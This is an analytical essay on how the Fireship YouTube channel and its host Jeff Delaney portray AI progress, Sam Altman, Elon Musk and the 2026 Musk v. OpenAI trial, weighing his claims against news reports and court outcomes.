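Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. When rumors spread on X in January 2025 that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI, Altman could have let them spread but instead complained about the hype, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*. His warning about GPT-4.5 a month later was similar, although a company can also benefit from low expectations just before a modest release. Neither statement fits a simple story in which Altman always talks up AGI for money.

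Some people who take AI seriously have little money at stake. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the programmer Dan Luu complains that skeptics dismiss everyone who disagrees with them as a self-interested liar. Luu does not work for an AI lab or one of its suppliers, and owns shares in AI companies mainly through ordinary index funds.

The same test applies to Fireship, which earns money from AI news and from sponsors that sell AI tools. This may give it a reason to exaggerate progress, but doubt also attracts viewers. The video on DeepSeek and the AI bubble had 4 million engagements on LunarCrush, compared with 1.5 million for Grok 4 and about 825,000 for the enthusiastic Genie 3 video. Delaney therefore has a commercial reason to announce both breakthroughs and crashes, and less reason to cover a model that is slightly better than the last one. Readers can't tell from these incentives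 which of his judgments are wrong.

### Where Delaney is less skeptical

The Genie 3 video came out on 6 August 2025, two days before the one on GPT-5. Google DeepMind's model turns a written prompt into a virtual world that a user can move around in while the model generates it. Delaney writes that this could lay the groundwork for AGI and bring "a huge leap forward in robotics". The idea is plausible because robots need an enormous amount of practice, which is slow and expensive in the real world, and their failures in a simulation would cost little. But the practice would only help if simulated objects behave like real ones, and they may not, even if they look convincing.

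The word "potentially" makes the claim cautious, but unlike in the descriptions of Grok 4 and GPT-5, no skeptical question follows. He links to Google DeepMind's own announcement as the source. He was similarly trusting two weeks earlier, when he wrote that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder had become the first model with downloadable weights to match Claude 4 at programming. Delaney is thus inconsistent in distrusting sellers' claims. He seems hardest on companies whose leaders boast, which is understandable in a comedian but doesn't reflect how good the evidence is.

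### The plateau claim in 2026

Delaney again said that language models had leveled off in his survey of technology trends on 14 January 2026, according to the automatic summaries in WordSpike's *The unhinged world of tech in 2026* (2026) and Summify's *The unhinged world of tech in 2026*, which agree on the main points. He cited the disappointing GPT-5 as evidence, but said investors would keep the bubble going for a few more years. He also expected human programmers to keep their jobs, partly to clean up bad code written by AI.

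Opinion among programmers was already moving the other way. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (Wiblin, 2026) recounts that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed himself two months later. Three days before Delaney's video, *Don't fall into the anti-AI hype* (Willison, 2026) recommended an essay in which the programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo argued that programming had changed for good, even if AI companies never earned back their money and the stock market crashed. Delaney could have been right about a financial bubble and wrong about a technical plateau, or the reverse.

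The companies themselves did not rule out a plateau. At an event with Altman in April 2026, an OpenAI speaker said "we may hit some wall", but expected extremely capable models quite soon.

It is hard to tell whether Delaney changed his mind as the year went on. Summify's partial list of his videos ends on 9 March 2026, and none of its titles from February and March mentions AGI. Those titles include "How AI is breaking the SaaS business model", about companies that rent out software, and "Cloudflare just slop forked Next.js". The first suggests that he took AI's commercial effects seriously, and the second that he still disliked much of the code it produced.

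Later results count heavily against a general plateau. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with the company's model, Claude. He released the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If the technology had stopped improving in 2025, it would not have contributed to that proof a year later. The narrower claim, that larger pretraining runs alone bring shrinking gains, may still be true.

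But mathematics is a favorable case, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, reviewed the year's evidence in July and found it less decisive than it first looked. He thinks one of the biggest open questions in AGI forecasting is the gap between clean work and messy work, such as dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) likewise describe a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change.

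Business figures from 2026 fit that view. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. That share does not measure the size of the effect, so companies that already profited from AI may have profited more. Still, the flat share is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI was about to take over most economically valuable work. Delaney's skepticism on that point has held up much better than his claim of a plateau.

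## How Sam Altman and Elon Musk are portrayed

Much of Delaney's AI news is about the people who run the companies, and he portrays Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI most fully. The best evidence is two Code Report episodes on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, from March 2024 and May 2026, because both have complete captions.

### Altman the salesman

Delaney usually portrays Altman as a man with something to sell, and complains about what the customer gives up. When he covered DevDay, OpenAI's conference for programmers, in October 2025, he criticized the company's plans rather than Altman's character. In his description, which LunarCrush reproduces, he wrote that Altman unleashed "a flurry of new features", but added that OpenAI's biggest bet is to turn ChatGPT into an operating system "that you're completely locked into". A programmer who builds an app inside ChatGPT depends on OpenAI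 for customers, rules and prices, and cannot easily take the app elsewhere. According to the automatic summary in WordSpike's *OpenAI just made your entire tech stack obsolete* (2025), Delaney also mentioned the appeal of reaching 800 million weekly users, but cautioned that two earlier attempts at the same idea had failed.

Delaney is ruder in the Sora 2 video, published six days earlier. He ridicules what people will do with OpenAI's video generator by calling it a "slop machine" in the title, but in the description he praises it as more accurate, realistic and controllable than anything before it. Fireship also posted a clip, made with Sora, in which Altman screams "Eat your slop, piggies" at people kneeling before bowls of pig feed.

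That clip prompted a rare published comment on the channel. Deni Ellis Béchard cites the clip in Scientific American's *Marilyn Monroe in Game of Thrones?* as an example of critics who condemned Sora's output as slop while making more of it. The criticism is mild and only partly fair, because a reviewer has to use a product to show what it does. Béchard also explains that Sora let people authorize the use of their own likeness and blocked uploaded images of anyone else. Altman had therefore probably agreed to appear in other people's clips, and the many spoofs of him also advertised Sora.

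Fireship's *OpenAI is ruthless* (June 2025) has a title about OpenAI's character, but the video covers a trademark dispute. According to its description, the hardware start-up iyO sued io, a start-up led by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, right after OpenAI bought io for $6.5 billion. The two names sound the same. Four days before the video came out, a judge temporarily barred OpenAI from using the name, and the company took down its io announcement and a film with Ive, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI embarrassingly pulls Jony Ive video, io announcement due to trademark suit* (2025).

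Delaney lists only one source for the episode, iyO's own complaint. The link ends in a tag that ChatGPT adds to addresses it supplies, so whoever prepared the video apparently found the complaint through ChatGPT. In the same week, *Sam Altman fires back at ‘silly’ lawsuit* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported Altman's claim that iyO's chief executive had persistently asked OpenAI for investment. By September the dispute looked less one-sided. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions at Hearing in ‘io’ Trademark Suit* (2025), the judge agreed that a new announcement on OpenAI's website resembled the old one, but she repeatedly pressed iyO for clear evidence that OpenAI had violated her order. The word "ruthless" implies that OpenAI knew about iyO and did not care, but a company can infringe a trademark without meaning to.

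When OpenAI announced in May 2025 that its nonprofit would stay in control, Delaney covered the news as the second topic in a video about Google's Gemini 2.5. The video's description on thereflex.nl is calm in tone, lists an analysis of the decision, and mentions neither Altman nor Musk. Control of OpenAI was arguably more important than the name of a gadget, but the story had no obvious villain, and Delaney did not give it its own title.

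### Zuckerberg, as described by Altman

Delaney titled another June 2025 video "Zuckerberg is looking pretty desperate right now". In the description he attributes this view to Altman, who had said that Meta's efforts to win the AI race were as desperate as they were expensive. Altman was hardly neutral, because Meta was trying to hire his researchers. Viewers who read the description can take that into account, but the title does not mention Altman.

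The underlying point had independent support. Goldman (2025), in *Meta’s ‘superintelligence’ effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble*, called Meta's new laboratory under Alexandr Wang "a bold bid for relevance" against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An outsider could see that Meta was behind and spending heavily to catch up, but a rival is a poor source on whether Mark Zuckerberg felt desperate. Less than a year later, Delaney told viewers about a memo that accused this same rival of a consistent pattern of lying.

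### Musk as hero and as plaintiff

In the episode of 2 March 2024, the day after he says Musk filed the suit, Delaney portrays Musk almost as a hero. He says that Musk helped to found OpenAI as a nonprofit, gave it more than $44 million, left the board in 2018 and refused a stake in the later for-profit company. According to VoiceTube's subtitles, he concedes that Musk has "a pretty good point" about the betrayal of OpenAI's founding agreement, and near the end he says that OpenAI should be open. He also mocks Musk for recent defeats in court and for predictions about space and technology that are "almost always wrong". He thinks the suit is extremely unlikely to succeed, but admits that he bases this opinion on "absolutely nothing".

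For all its jokes, the episode is informative about institutions. Delaney explains that OpenAI's nonprofit owns a company, which controls a holding company, which owns most of a "capped profit" business, one that limits how much investors can earn. He also quotes Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, boasting that Microsoft would have everything it needed if OpenAI disappeared. This gives viewers a decent idea of how a charity could become so dependent on one investor.

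Delaney is less helpful on the strangest part of the complaint, Musk's claim that GPT-4 was already AGI and that Q* was an even stronger candidate. He answers it with the joke about Musk's bad predictions, but Musk's record as a forecaster has no bearing on the legal argument behind the claim. Microsoft's license covered only technology short of AGI, so if a court had accepted that GPT-4 was AGI, Microsoft would have had no right to it.

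Nearly all the facts in Musk's favor came from his own side. Three days after the episode, OpenAI published emails about his 2017 attempt to become chief executive and majority owner, which made it much harder to portray him as the hero.

In February 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and his lawyer said they wanted to return it to its original charitable mission. Altman replied on X with an offer to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion, as O'Brien (2025) reported in *Elon Musk-led group proposes buying OpenAI for $97.4 billion*. Delaney discussed the bid and the reply in a video about xAI's new model, according to Chaindesk's automatic summary, *Is Elon’s Grok 3 the new AI king?*. The topic suited the video, since xAI was one of the bidders and a competitor of OpenAI. The nonprofit's directors, not Altman, had to decide on the offer.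 Even if Musk never expected to win, a public bid of that size made it harder for OpenAI to compensate the nonprofit cheaply in any later restructuring.

By the trial in the spring of 2026, Delaney portrayed nobody as a hero. In The Code Report's *I can't believe this trial is real* (2026), he introduces Musk as the "richest and sexiest man alive" and Altman as "a poor gay man", a joke about Altman's statement that he owns no shares in OpenAI. Greg Brockman, the company's president, "somehow owns $30 billion of the thing Sam doesn't own", and Nadella is "the only adult in the room". Delaney concludes that "both sides are terrible", though he still thinks that what OpenAI's leaders have done to it is "messed up". The trial had supplied much more material about everyone, so the new portrayal does not show that he had changed his mind about Musk as a person.

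### The trial episode and the verdict

Delaney predicted that Musk would lose. Three days later, on 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury rejected Musk's claims after about two hours of deliberation. The jurors found that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for filing the suit, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

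Delaney never mentions the deadline. He gives three other weaknesses in Musk's case: Musk had wanted a for-profit OpenAI himself, no firm contract obliged it to stay a nonprofit, and Musk had admitted that xAI distilled OpenAI's models, meaning it trained its own models on their answers. The first and third are good reasons to doubt Musk's motives. The second is weaker than it sounds, because Musk was suing for breach of charitable trust. Such a claim depends on what the donor gave the money for and does not need an ordinary commercial contract.

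According to the Daily Journal, OpenAI and Microsoft had raised the filing deadline as a defense twice before the trial, first in a motion to dismiss the case and then in a request for judgment without a trial. OpenAI argued that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or that he was not aware of it, until Microsoft's investment in 2023 removed the limits on investors' profits. He needed the later date because he sued in 2024, and the three-year limit reached back only to 2021.

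Delaney had most of what he needed to explain this. He had described the capped-profit structure in 2024, and in the trial episode he mentions Musk's takeover attempt in 2017, his departure in 2018 and Microsoft's first investment. He presents these events as a feud, with a meeting in a "haunted mansion" and a painting of a Tesla that Musk carried off in anger. Delaney acknowledges that the anecdotes come from Brockman's testimony but does not mention that Brockman was a defendant with billions of dollars at stake.

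Delaney is least fair to the judge. After correctly noting that the jury was only advisory, he says he can tell "just by looking at her" that she will not like Musk. He adds that her husband worked for the Obama administration, so the case was over before it started. In fact, she had twice refused to end the case over the deadline, reasoning that a jury should settle the disputed facts. She had also said before deliberations that she would probably follow the jury's finding, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. The jury ruled unanimously against Musk. The line about her looks may be only a joke, but Delaney offers it as a reason for his forecast, and a viewer who believed him would have thought the verdict was political.

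Delaney deserves only a little credit for the forecast. He put Musk's chances below the 32% on the betting site Polymarket. If he meant 10%, he gave Musk a 90% chance of losing, compared with 68% on Polymarket. Musk's loss therefore favors Delaney's estimate over the market's by a factor of only about 1.3.

Many of the other facts are accurate. Delaney put Musk's donations at $38 million, as did news reports on the verdict, after giving $44 million in his earlier episode. He described Musk's demands clearly, including the removal of Altman and Brockman. He rounded up generously when he said OpenAI's value was approaching $1 trillion, since Daily Sabah put it at $850 billion. He also said that Musk quit the board in 2018 "and started XAI", but Musk founded that company five years later.

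Because the deadline settled the case, the jury did not need to decide whether Microsoft had helped with a breach. It also did not rule on OpenAI's defense of "unclean hands", the principle that a court may refuse to help someone who has behaved wrongly in the same matter. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, this defense concerned Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's employees for a rival business. A later video could not fairly cite the verdict as proof that OpenAI had honored its commitments to its donors.

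Musk called the decision a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal, PBS reported. The current status of the appeal is unclear. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the deadline was a question of fact, and she said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury, according to Fortune. The verdict removed an obstacle to OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public.

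### What the characters leave out

Describing the people involved is a good way to explain conflicts of interest. Delaney tells viewers that Shivon Zilis, the mother of four of Musk's children, sat on OpenAI's board and kept Musk informed about the company, which became a serious problem when he launched a competitor. This is much clearer than a chart of OpenAI's subsidiaries would be. A story about a person can also introduce a technical subject. Delaney put the arrest of Pavel Durov, the head of Telegram, in the title of an August 2024 video and promised in the description to explain how encrypted messaging works. The trial episode needed a similar explanation of charitable trusts and filing deadlines.

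Fireship's account also says little about the people who tried to supervise Altman. Delaney calls Ilya Sutskever "the vibes based AI safety priest". He reports that Sutskever's memo accused Altman of lying and setting his executives against each other, but not what Altman allegedly lied about. He does not mention Helen Toner, so viewers do not hear her argument that the board could not do its job without reliable information. He also omits the disputed safety approvals for GPT-4.

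Fireship is harshest on Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, calling her "Sam's Brutus", who "snaked him from the inside". This treats the crisis as a story about loyalty, in which an executive who gives directors evidence against her boss is a traitor. But the board's job was to supervise Altman, and it could hardly have done that if his colleagues had kept their doubts to themselves.

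The 2024 episode similarly omits that Adam D'Angelo, one of the three directors then in office, had voted to fire Altman. Delaney names all three and jokes about how little anyone trusts people from Facebook, Salesforce and the government. He also makes the smaller mistake of placing D'Angelo at Facebook, which D'Angelo had left years earlier, before founding the question-and-answer site Quora.

At the trial, Musk presented himself as a leading advocate of AI safety, while OpenAI replied that he had been content with a for-profit company as long as he expected to control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Musk also tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the case, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). Delaney knew part of that record, because he had asked about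 Grok's "MechaHitler" episode the year before, but he does not mention it here.

Other media also emphasized the drama. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, compared the trial to a soap opera, citing backstabbing, secret diary entries and pleading text messages. On the witness stand, Musk reduced his case to the slogan "It's not OK to steal a charity," according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026).

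A video about the same people can also be about institutions. AI in Context, a YouTube channel run by 80,000 Hours, made a film about Altman's firing and return because its earlier videos had left open the question "What holds AI makers accountable?" The producers asked several former directors and executives for interviews but got none. They also regretted having no time to cover how Musk went from funding OpenAI to suing it, so they evidently saw no conflict between telling personal stories and examining how a board works.

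Willison quotes a trial exhibit, an October 2022 email in which Altman told the board that he wanted to release a language model for ordinary home computers "before Stability or someone else does". He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. The email would have suited Delaney's oldest joke about OpenAI, that it is not open. But Delaney treats openness as a generous policy that OpenAI abandoned for profit, while Altman saw it here as a way to hold back competitors.
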